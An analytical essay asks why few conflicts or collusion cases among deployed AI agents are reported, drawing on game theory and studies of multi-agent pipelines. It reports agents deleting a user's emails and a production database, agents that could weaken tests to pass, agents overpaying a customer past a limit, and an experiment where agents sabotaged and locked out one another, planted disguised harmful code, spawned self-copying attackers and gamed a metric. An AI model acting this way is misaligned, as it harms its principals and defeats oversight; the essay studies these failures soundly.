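# Shared ownership of AI agents as an explanation for the scarcity of reported conflict and collusion

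## The explanation and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and then plans the next step. In a multi-agent system, one agent's actions can change what another does or knows, whether the agents exchange messages or only edit the same file. Researchers have warned for years that such agents might fight over scarce resources, fix prices together or fail to reach deals that would have suited everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty authors, gathers these warnings. Its real-world cases mostly concern older trading and pricing algorithms, and its evidence on language-model agents comes from experiments.

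Companies have since deployed a great many agents, and few failures of this kind have been reported. The agent failures that are reported tend to involve a single agent and its own user. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases in which the agent had no rival. In one, an agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, and in the other, a coding agent deleted a live production database.

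Perhaps most deployed agents have little to fight or bargain over because they work only with agents owned by the same company, which gives each a part of one job and runs them all for its own benefit. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that multi-agent systems were still rare, that the existing ones often ran under tight control, and that AI systems did not yet meet in large numbers with partly conflicting interests. The explanation is plausible but easy to state too loosely, mostly by treating "one owner" and "one goal" as the same thing.

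### Shared goals and mixed motives

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In a common-principal pipeline, all the agents act for one principal and each handles part of one task. It often has an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A typical example is a coding assistant that starts several worker agents to fix different files.

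In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called the opposite situation a mixed-motive game. He objected that game theory had a good word for pure conflict but lumped everything else together as "nonzero-sum". In his example, Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching Holmes, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, the game is mixed-motive. Schelling added that the mixture lies in the relation between the players, each of whom may know perfectly well what they want.

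Two parties share a goal if they rank every pair of possible outcomes the same way. The setting is mixed-motive if they agree about at least one pair and disagree about at least one other. For example, a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale at a fair price to no sale, but disagree about whether the price should be 40 or 50.

People normally have mixed motives when they deal with each other. The background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared, credits him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people combine common and conflicting interests. Hammond and colleagues observe that even teammates who both want to win may each want to score the winning point. It is far easier to give two software agents exactly the same objective than two people, which makes the common-principal pipeline very unusual and gives the explanation some force.

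Economists studied groups with a shared goal before anyone could build AI agents that had one. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, identified the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, and Marschak and Radner (1972) covered the subject at book length in *Economic theory of teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. A team can do badly because the member who must act may lack a fact that another member has, but no member gains by hiding that fact.

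### Which failures need opposed interests

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is failure to act together despite having the same goal. Their definition of conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes both a war and a sale that fell through, which leave quite different traces, so it helps to keep "conflict" for harmful competition between agents whose goals differ and to use "bargaining failure" for a missed agreement that would have left every party better off. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals did not want.

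Conflict and bargaining failure both require some disagreement about outcomes, so they cannot occur when agents fully share their goals. Miscoordination still can. Suppose two agents each write half of a program, and each must choose a data format before seeing the other's choice. The program works only if the formats match, and both agents receive the same payoff, shown in each cell.

| | Agent 2 picks format A | Agent 2 picks format B |
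|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks format A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks format B | 0 | 1 |

If both agents choose at random between two formats, the program fails half the time, and with ten formats it would fail nine times in ten. But every outcome is good for both agents or bad for both, so they have nothing to divide and neither can threaten the other. One message ("use A") solves the problem, since the sender has no reason to lie and the receiver has no reason to ignore it. Even without a message, the agents may beat chance if one option stands out. Schelling reports that people told to name the same positive number as everyone else mostly choose 1.

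Agents that share a goal can still fail often. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When one copy was trained on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left), the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce such failures. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

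A common owner offers much less protection against collusion than against conflict. The little game rules out collusion only because it contains nobody else to harm and because the agents' payoff is also what their principal wants. Suppose instead that both agents score a point whenever the tests pass, but the principal wants working software. The agents then share exactly the same goal, and they can achieve it together by weakening the tests. Hammond and colleagues explicitly allow that agents with matching interests can collude if they are jointly misaligned, meaning that their common aim departs from what people intended.

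The explanation also risks being circular. If conflict by definition requires different goals, then agents with the same goal cannot conflict, and no observation could show otherwise. The testable parts of the explanation are whether companies actually give their agents the same goal and how often agents of different principals interact with something at stake.

### A sale that fails with nobody at fault

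Suppose instead that the agents have different principals. One wants to buy an item worth v to its principal, and the other wants to sell it at a cost of c to its own. Both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1, and each agent knows only its own number. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a rule for such a sale in which the two sides submit sealed offers. In its usual form, if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, the item sells at the price halfway between them.

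Honest offers do not survive here. Suppose the seller's agent asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so that its asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. Consider a buyer's agent that raises its bid b by a tiny amount. The raise wins a few extra sales, each worth v − b. It also adds half the raise to the price of every sale that the old bid would have won anyway, which means all those with asks between 1/4 and b. Gain and loss balance when

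v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same calculation for the seller confirms the ask of 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither agent can then do better by changing its own rule, so the pair is an equilibrium, called linear because both rules are straight lines. Under these rules, the bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. On a square with v along one side and c along the other, those cases fill a triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of (3/4)²/2 = 9/32.

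A sale would benefit both sides whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time, but the agents trade only about 28% of the time. They miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile deals. For example, if the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48, the seller asks about 0.52, and there is no sale. The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the agents still capture 27/32 of the total possible benefit, or about 84%.

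Better rules can't remove the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, in general, no voluntary arrangement completes every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. The 9/32 figure comes from the linear equilibrium, and *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other equilibria of the same game, some with no gains from trade at all. Human behaviour gives the linear equilibrium some support. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people bid in roughly the linear way and captured a large part of the gains. These experiments don't show whether language models bid the same way.

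This failure is relevant to the scarcity of reports because it looks ordinary. Neither agent malfunctioned or broke a rule, and each principal sees only an offer that the other side declined.

### One owner, several goals

If one principal owned both sides of that sale, the agents could compare v with c and trade whenever v was larger, recovering every lost deal. This is the simplest form of the shared-ownership explanation. It works only if the owner also gives both agents the owner's goal, and owners often don't. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* notes that the sealed-offer game itself "arises naturally" when one division of a firm supplies another and the firm has to set an internal price. The supplying division knows its costs, the receiving division knows its benefits, and each is concerned with its own accounts.

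*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) works out the general version. A head office makes a decision that affects several divisions and relies on what their managers report. The head office wants the largest total profit, but each division keeps its own, so a manager may gain by sending false information even though everyone works for the same organisation. Paying every manager a share of the total profit removes this incentive and makes them behave like a team. However, their pay then no longer separates good managers from bad ones, since a mistake by one lowers everybody's pay. A company that runs AI agents faces a similar choice. Scoring each agent on its own results shows which agents are useful but also gives them different goals.

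*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how two agents with the same owner could come into conflict. A retailer has one agent that must keep products in stock and another that must keep cash out of unsold inventory. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts happen, but no step in it looks far-fetched.

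Agents with different owners can also have nearly the same goal. Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on the same road, each with a different owner, as close to a team, because both would lose far more in a crash than either could gain by pushing ahead. Ownership is therefore a proxy for whether the agents' goals conflict, which is what matters. It may be a good proxy, depending on how often companies give their own systems conflicting goals.

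A related classification needs the same care. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on, or under the terms of a platform such as a marketplace.
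- Open environments: agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

In this scheme, miscoordination and spreading errors already appear under singular governance, while failures of strategy and incentive enter only at the federated tier. That fits the shared-ownership explanation well, but the tiers are based on who can set the rules, and goals can vary within a tier. The federated tier includes both the thirteen banks that jointly tested fraud detection in a 2025 trial by Swift, the payment-messaging network, and rival sellers' pricing agents in one marketplace. Reid and colleagues also let "organisation" mean a division or even a team, so two departments of one company can form a federated system. A system can also change tier without its owner noticing. For example, a customer-service agent leaves singular governance once a customer sends their own agent to talk to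 it.

### Three explanations for the missing reports

The expected number of reports is roughly N × p × r, where N is the number of encounters between agents with opposed interests, p is the chance that such an encounter ends in conflict, collusion or bargaining failure, and r is the chance that somebody notices the failure, traces it to the agents and makes it public. This count excludes collusion between agents that share a goal against their own principal. Separating the three factors distinguishes the rival explanations, because a small value of any one of them could account for the scarcity of reports.

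The exposure explanation is that N is small, meaning that deployed agents seldom meet agents with opposed interests, mainly because they work alongside agents of the same principal. Pactum's negotiating agents, for example, bargain with Walmart's suppliers, but the supplier's side is still human, according to Reid and colleagues. If this view is right, failures inside pipelines should be overwhelmingly miscoordination and spreading errors, and the exceptions should cluster where a company has given its agents conflicting targets. Agents with opposed interests that do meet, in an experiment or in the field, should conflict or collude at a noticeable rate.

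According to the under-reporting explanation, r is small, and failures happen without anyone noticing, attributing or publishing them. Reid and colleagues give one reason to think so: public incident databases capture harms only after they become public, and companies have reputations to protect. If this explanation is right, complete records should show more failures than the news does. The gap should be widest for failures that look like normal business, such as a declined offer or a price slightly above the competitive one, and narrowest for dramatic failures. Better logging should also raise the number of reported failures, even if nobody deploys new agents.

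The remaining possibility is that p is small because agents are too constrained or too accommodating to fight. In many of the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe, only one agent is active at a time, and it stops after passing on a query, so it has little opportunity to retaliate. Developers also train language models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues note that such models tend to defer to a group's consensus instead of checking it. If these limits explain the lack of conflict, agents of different owners should mostly get along even under close observation, and conflict should rise when companies widen their agents' permissions. But an accommodating agent might still accept a bad price for its principal or go along with a rival's suggestion to keep prices high, so this explanation does not predict that collusion will be rare.

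Some early experiments count against the idea that language models are simply too nice. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old, and the simulations were very different from workplaces such as a procurement department.

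The explanations can all be partly true. Because the factors multiply, a rise in reports after one of them changes does not show that the others were large. The best evidence would come from places where agents of different owners meet with opposed interests, broad permissions and a complete record of what they did. Frequent failures there would mean that p is not small, so exposure and under-reporting would have to explain why reports are scarce overall. Few or no failures there would count against the exposure explanation. Where nobody keeps such a record, an absence of reports is much weaker evidence, because its weight depends on how likely anyone was to notice a failure.

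## How organisations deploy agents, and how those systems fail

Counting how often agents with opposed interests meet would help test the exposure explanation, but the main surveys of deployed agents don't include such a count. They cover related questions, such as who uses the agents and how long the agents run without a person stepping in. Their findings suggest that such meetings were rare up to mid-2026, and that shared ownership is only part of the reason, because many agents seem to meet no other agent at all.

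### Whom deployed agents serve

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the percentages rest on fewer than 86 answers.

Of the 67 systems whose builders named the main users, 92.5% served people. Employees of the deploying organisation were the main users of 52%, and outside customers of 40%. The other five systems served software, which could equally be another agent or an internal service.

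Most of the systems also had limited autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of tasks in advance. One team's agent could read the company's live systems and draft bug reports about them but could not change anything.

These figures fit the exposure explanation, but they show whom agents serve, not whose agents they encounter. One of the interviewed teams had built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. In the survey's terms, this system serves people, but its output goes to an insurer that would sometimes prefer to refuse and may have its own agent reading the request.

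The percentages are also shares of systems, so they don't measure how often agents from different companies meet. About a quarter of the surveyed systems served tens of thousands to more than a million users a day. If one of these dealt with other companies' agents, it could produce more encounters than all the small systems combined.

The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 67, finding five systems would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Pan and colleagues recruited through events and a course run from Berkeley, an industry meetup and their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They left out abandoned projects, which might have included agents that got in each other's way. They present the results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of prevalence. The data are also old for this field.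 The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models can work for much longer without help, so the ten-step figure has probably risen.

### Many agents meet no other agent

Reid and colleagues provide newer evidence, but no percentages. For their August 2026 report, they consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that sell agents, ten of whom they thank by name. They found that organisations own many agents but rarely design them to work together. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools start worker agents for parts of a job. Hand-offs between customer-service agents hardly count as working together, since the two agents have nothing to discuss.

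Shared ownership can prevent conflict only between agents that interact. An isolated agent has little exposure to conflict whoever owns it, so the absence of conflict is no evidence that its goals are compatible with those of an agent in the next department. Once companies start connecting their agents, those that had only been isolated would lose their protection from conflict, while those with the same goal would keep it.

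Reid and colleagues mention two ways agents already meet without anyone planning it. Inside one organisation, assistants acting for different employees can encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. If two assistants must schedule a meeting and each tries to keep its own employee's Friday afternoon free, their goals partly conflict, even though one company pays for both. Customers have also begun to send their own agents to companies' customer-service systems.

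The consultation covered only ten people, who can report what their companies meant to build more reliably than what their agents encountered. It is good evidence that few companies have set out to make agents bargain with each other, but weaker evidence about accidental encounters between agents.

A third source, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), documents 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. The selection leaves out specialised agents and those that companies keep for internal use. Agents that negotiate procurement or set prices would not have qualified, though they are the most likely to face an opponent.

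Eight of the 30 products had known security incidents or reported security concerns. Most of the documented incidents involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The attacker's interests conflict with the user's, but the attacker doesn't need an agent, only some text.

The index also shows why outsiders would struggle to count encounters. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells other people or websites by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six identified themselves to websites just as an ordinary Chrome browser does. A shop's agent could therefore serve a shopper's agent while the shop recorded only another visitor. In that case N would be larger than anyone knew, and r would be small because nobody could trace a failed deal to two agents.

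### Inside one pipeline

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common-principal pipeline in unusual detail. The system, a feature called Research, answers questions that need a lot of searching. It works as follows:

1. The lead agent, which is the orchestrator, analyses the user's question and makes a plan. It saves the plan separately, because the system cuts off the agent's working text if it grows beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
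2. The lead agent starts several subagents, usually three to five. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. The subagents search at the same time. Each judges what it has found and adjusts its next search.
4. The subagents return their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to start another round.
5. A citation agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources, and the user gets the answer.

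Subagents here have little chance to develop private goals. The lead agent writes each subagent's objective for that one question, and the subagent has no customers or profits of its own to protect. Anthropic evaluated the system by grading the finished answer on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. This resembles Groves's remedy of paying every manager from the total profit, since no part of the system does better by making another look worse.

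Subagents also have nothing to bargain over and, in the 2025 version, had no way to bargain. They could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent waited for the whole group to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. The lead agent also decided how much effort a question deserved, so subagents never had to argue for a bigger share. It followed rules that Anthropic had written into its instructions. Under these rules, a simple fact got one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, and a comparison got two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.

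Each subagent still has private information, because it reads pages that the others have not seen. This makes the system very close to a team in the economists' sense, and its early failures were the kind that teams have. Some versions started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

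That result is about what chance would produce. If three subagents each pick one of three topics at random, they cover 3 × (1 − (2/3)³), or about 2.1 topics on average, and all three only two times in nine. If the lead agent gives clearer instructions that assign each subagent a different topic, they can cover all three every time.

Adding agents doesn't correct an error that they all make. Anthropic's early agents had such a shared bias, without any collusion. Human testers noticed that they consistently chose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over better but lower-ranked sources such as academic PDFs.

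This account comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and describes the system as of June 2025. Anthropic expected to let subagents work more independently later, which would reopen some of the closed channels. It also reported that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and so made economic sense only for valuable tasks, which might make them uncommon. On its internal test, though, the group of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%.

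### Failures among agents with a common goal

Studies of these failures usually start with MAST, a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators studied seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, and the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 traces, or step-by-step records of what the agents did. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure under three headings: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

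"Misalignment between agents" covers failures such as restarting a conversation for no reason, failing to ask for clarification and drifting away from the task, none of which requires opposed goals. Two other types, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, come closer to rivalry. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to a different set of agents, defines these two as failing to share relevant information and disregarding feedback, without mentioning a motive. An omission could look the same in a trace whether a seller's agent hid a defect to get a better price or an agent in a pipeline left it out because it did not realise that anyone needed to know.

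Cemri and colleagues were unlikely to find conflict, because the systems they studied worked together on benchmark tasks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that earlier failure studies assume a single orchestrator, a shared workspace or a single principal. The absence of conflict from the MAST taxonomy is therefore not evidence that conflict is rare in deployed systems. The taxonomy does show that agents can fail in many ways without disagreeing about the goal.

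Some of the failures in such collections had little to do with the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems by rereading them and also scanned the raw records by computer. In one hand-crafted set, 45% of the failures ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Labels that blame a particular agent or step can't describe this kind of failure.

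Ma, Shukla and colleagues, in *EAIR* (2026), used an AI auditor to search 100 traces from the MAST data for failures in how agents interacted, and it reported 29. Repeatedly, one agent passed on a guess or an unfinished step and the next agent treated it as settled. In one coding run, an agent said it still had to install a library before it could run a test, and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the fix verified, an error that benefited nobody.

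Agents that share a goal often fail to coordinate even when they can message each other. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes CooperBench, an experiment in which pairs of agents shared more than 650 programming tasks. The best coding agents lost nearly half their ability when they worked in pairs, and letting them send messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that a planned edit would clash with its own. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead. This was miscoordination rather than conflict, because the researchers merged the two agents' code and tested the result, so neither agent could gain by spoiling the other's work. Without that context, the exchange looks like a fight over territory, so anyone who counts conflicts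 from logs needs to know how to tell the two apart.

Messages between agents can also get lost or damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials in which they dropped, delayed or altered messages, with some undisturbed runs for comparison. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The researchers caused these faults themselves, so the figure does not measure how often messages go wrong in ordinary use.

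The layout of the system mattered much more than the model. When messages went wrong, a flat arrangement still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, against 3.3% for a chain of agents and 3.2% for a hierarchy, mainly because an agent that missed some evidence could often get it by another route. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed cases, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5%. A company that sends everything through one orchestrator removes opportunities for bargaining, but it may also remove the other routes by which agents could get evidence they missed.

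The same experiments are relevant to the under-reporting explanation because some failures were hard to notice. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. Among failures where part of a message went missing, the share was 76.2%. The agents had no reason to conceal these failures, and the researchers were recording everything. Failures are presumably harder to spot in an ordinary office, where fewer people are looking.

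Evidence from production systems is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 production incidents and stresses failures at the boundaries between components, which monitoring each component separately can miss. The interviews by Pan and colleagues identified three recurring reliability problems that can occur without an opponent: gaps in testing, more errors on more complex tasks, and trouble connecting agents to older software.

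Agents' failure to check each other's claims could become more serious outside the pipeline, where it could lose a buyer money rather than just reduce accuracy. In more than 2,500 runs with agents of separate principals, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They point out that a false claim that goes unchecked is usually a mistake when it comes from a colleague, but is sometimes a strategy when it comes from a counterpart.

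### Different targets under one owner

None of the failures described so far requires one agent to gain from another's loss. Ma and colleagues came closer to this in simulations by giving agents of the same company different roles and, in some cases, different rewards. They analysed 1,158 runs of five invented office workflows, with ten language models in each.

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure | What in the setup encouraged it |
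|---|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Service agents together pay one customer more than the $40 limit | 47 of 60 | Each agent had its own performance target |
| Outage review | Reviewer wrongly blames an outside supplier | 24 of 120 when a powerful vice-president had blamed it, 2 of 120 when an intern had | Contradicting the vice-president carried a career penalty |
| Discount approval | Email to the customer misstates whether the company has approved a discount or begun to consider it | 38 of 150 | The customer database had no way to record an informal opinion |
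| Confidential records | Employee receives restricted information | 70 of 90 | The request did not carry the employee's permissions |
| Contract review | Orchestrator passes over the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 | Reviewers rated their own abilities |

The last three failures involve information. A manager was personally leaning towards a discount, and after a few summaries this was reported as an approved discount. The agents with access to confidential records could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but none did in 90 runs.

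The compensation case is different. Five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn, and each could pay up to $20 without asking anyone. In one run, the first three paid $15, $20 and $5, which used up the quarterly limit of $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15. An agent that cared only about the company's interests and policies would have stopped at $40. When Ma and colleagues increased the pressure to meet targets, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

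Even so, the agents did not come into conflict. The limit appeared in a staff handbook, but no software enforced it, so one agent's payment never prevented another's. The company bore the whole loss. If it had enforced the limit and kept the separate targets, the agents would have had a fixed budget to compete for, and they might have behaved more like the retailer's stock and cash agents.

In this simulation, the customer's interests were the most clearly opposed to the company's. Another language model played the customer and was instructed to seek money from each agent without mentioning earlier payments. So the failure closest to conflict inside a company also involved an outsider who wanted the company's money.

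Much of the high failure rate comes from the simulation's design. Checking the payment history took six simulated minutes, while the targets for handling a whole request were six to ten minutes. The software also blocked messages between agents about past compensation. Each of the ten models had only six runs. Five models broke the limit in every run, and the two best broke it in two runs each. The simulation shows that separate targets can lead agents to break a shared rule, but it can't show how often this happens in real companies.

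In the outage review, a change to the company's own software had caused the outage, but the reviewer had a private reason to go along with a false claim about the cause. It stood to lose more career points for publishing a correction or formally dissenting when the vice-president had power over it. In a smaller test of 48 runs, that power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while a senior title alone did not raise it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, a company can create opposed interests among its agents just by copying the incentives of its human staff.

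Common ownership did make these failures easier to fix, because a single owner can change the rules for every agent involved without having to negotiate with another company. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose each workflow and change its rules, for example by sending the employee's permissions along with the request. In 100 new runs with one model setup, the original failures came back only three times.

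Two of the 13 risks on their full list are much closer to collusion and conflict than anything in the table. In one, a procurement agent and a budget agent keep approving each other's requests quickly while giving everyone else's a full check. In the other, one product team's agents repeatedly win scarce computing capacity while teams with an equal claim wait. Ma and colleagues defined both risks but did not test either.

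## Agents of one company given incompatible instructions

In simulations by Ma and colleagues, agents with separate targets overspent their company's money but did not obstruct each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents working on the same server sabotaged each other, although nobody had told them to.

### Three agents and one server

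Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in the programming language Python. Anthropic assigned each agent a different language to rewrite it in, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

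All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were interfering on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the server and protected their own work. Some disguised harmful code as another agent's, and some wrote programs that copied themselves and kept attacking without further instructions.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: an agent won by locking the others out.
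- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the dispute, for example by standing down.
- Not settled: none of these happened in the four hours.

The results varied greatly between models. Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained by June 2026, ended in a truce in 98% of its episodes. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, settled 61% and 60% of their episodes by force. Dozens of episodes with these two models were still unsettled at the end, while most with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

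Agents that reached a truce had not always got along before it. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked other agents out before resolving the dispute, and some of these episodes count as truces because the winner later reversed the lockout. Mythos 5 failed about 2% of the time when judged by how episodes ended. The failure rate is higher if conflict means harmful competition, because a lockout then counts as conflict even if an apology follows.

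The agents usually reached a truce by leaving each other messages in files or alongside their code changes. They apologised, removed the harmful code, explained that their instructions clashed and asked for a human to step in.

### Why one owner was not enough

The three agents were like assistants whose bosses, all at the same company, had each ordered something different without checking with the others. The company presumably wanted one working backend, but no agent's instructions mentioned the other two agents.

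How an agent should respond depends on what it values besides its instruction. Suppose it scores 1 if the backend ends up in the language it was told to use and 0 otherwise. It should then never give up, because giving up guarantees a 0 and continuing to fight has some chance of scoring 1.

Now suppose it scores 2 for a working backend in its own language, 1 for a working backend in another agent's language and 0 if the fight never ends. If three evenly matched agents fight, and w is the chance that any of them wins, each can expect

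2 × w/3 + 1 × 2w/3 = 4w/3.

If two agents accept the third's version, they get 1 each, which is better than fighting when w is below 3/4. A fair contest to choose the language is worth 4/3 to each agent on average, which is better than fighting when w is below 1. The setting is therefore mixed-motive, because the agents prefer different languages but all prefer any working version to an endless fight.

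In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held such a contest, comparing how well the application performed in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the codebase. Under the first set of scores they would have had no reason to honour the result, so they must have been giving weight to something other than their own instructions.

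This was more peaceful than a lockout, but it may not have been what the company wanted. The company might have chosen TypeScript because its engineers already knew it, which a speed test would not reveal. The two agents abandoned their instructions under a deal that no human had approved. If their principals would have objected, the deal was close to a mild form of collusion. Asking a human to choose avoids this problem.

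The experiment refutes the simplest version of the exposure explanation, in which agents with the same owner have nothing to fight about. The results are consistent with the version based on goals, which predicts that agents with incompatible goals will often clash when they meet, whoever owns them. The results also count against the idea that language models are too accommodating to fight, and this evidence is stronger for the older models.

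Anthropic's other experiments help separate the effect of sharing a codebase from that of incompatible instructions. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared code repository. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but few made it into the game. Many clashed with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by each keeping to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

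Anthropic describes these problems as poor coordination and mentions no sabotage. The comparison is inexact because the game-builders knew about each other and had a message forum, which the three agents on the server lacked. Still, the same older models that fought over the backend mostly just got in each other's way when they had a common project.

When the agents asked for a human, one person with authority over all three could have ended the dispute by picking a language. Agents of rival companies could ask their own principals, but those principals might also disagree.

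### Did the experimenters build in the conflict?

Anthropic chose instructions that could not all be carried out, so the experiment can't show how often companies give their agents conflicting instructions. In the formula N × p × r, it provides evidence about p, the chance that an encounter goes wrong, but not about N, the number of encounters.

But Anthropic built only the disagreement into the set-up. The agents came up with the sabotage themselves, and they could have stopped and asked for help, as some eventually did. The outcome also varied between models, so the set-up did not dictate it.

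Several other conditions made a fight more likely or more damaging. The agents began with no knowledge of each other, worked for hours without a person stepping in and had extensive control over the server. In one episode, a Mythos Preview agent reasoned that it had administrator rights and could cut off the other two. It recognised that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against a continuing fight that would leave the live application unusable. An agent without those rights could not have seriously considered the option. Testing the agents with fewer rights, or telling them about each other at the start, would show how much each condition contributed.

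With 120 episodes per model, the differences between models are convincing, but only for this scenario. A model that settles a dispute over programming languages might behave differently in a dispute over money. The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, so they were likely to share suspicions and try the same tactics. A mixed group might escalate less, or might find it harder to agree.

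The 98% figure needs another qualification, because a model might behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, a report on their abilities and risks, notes that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider whether it is in a test. When Anthropic artificially reduced this awareness in other tests, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically, so test awareness probably isn't the whole reason for the truces.

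### The incident before the experiment

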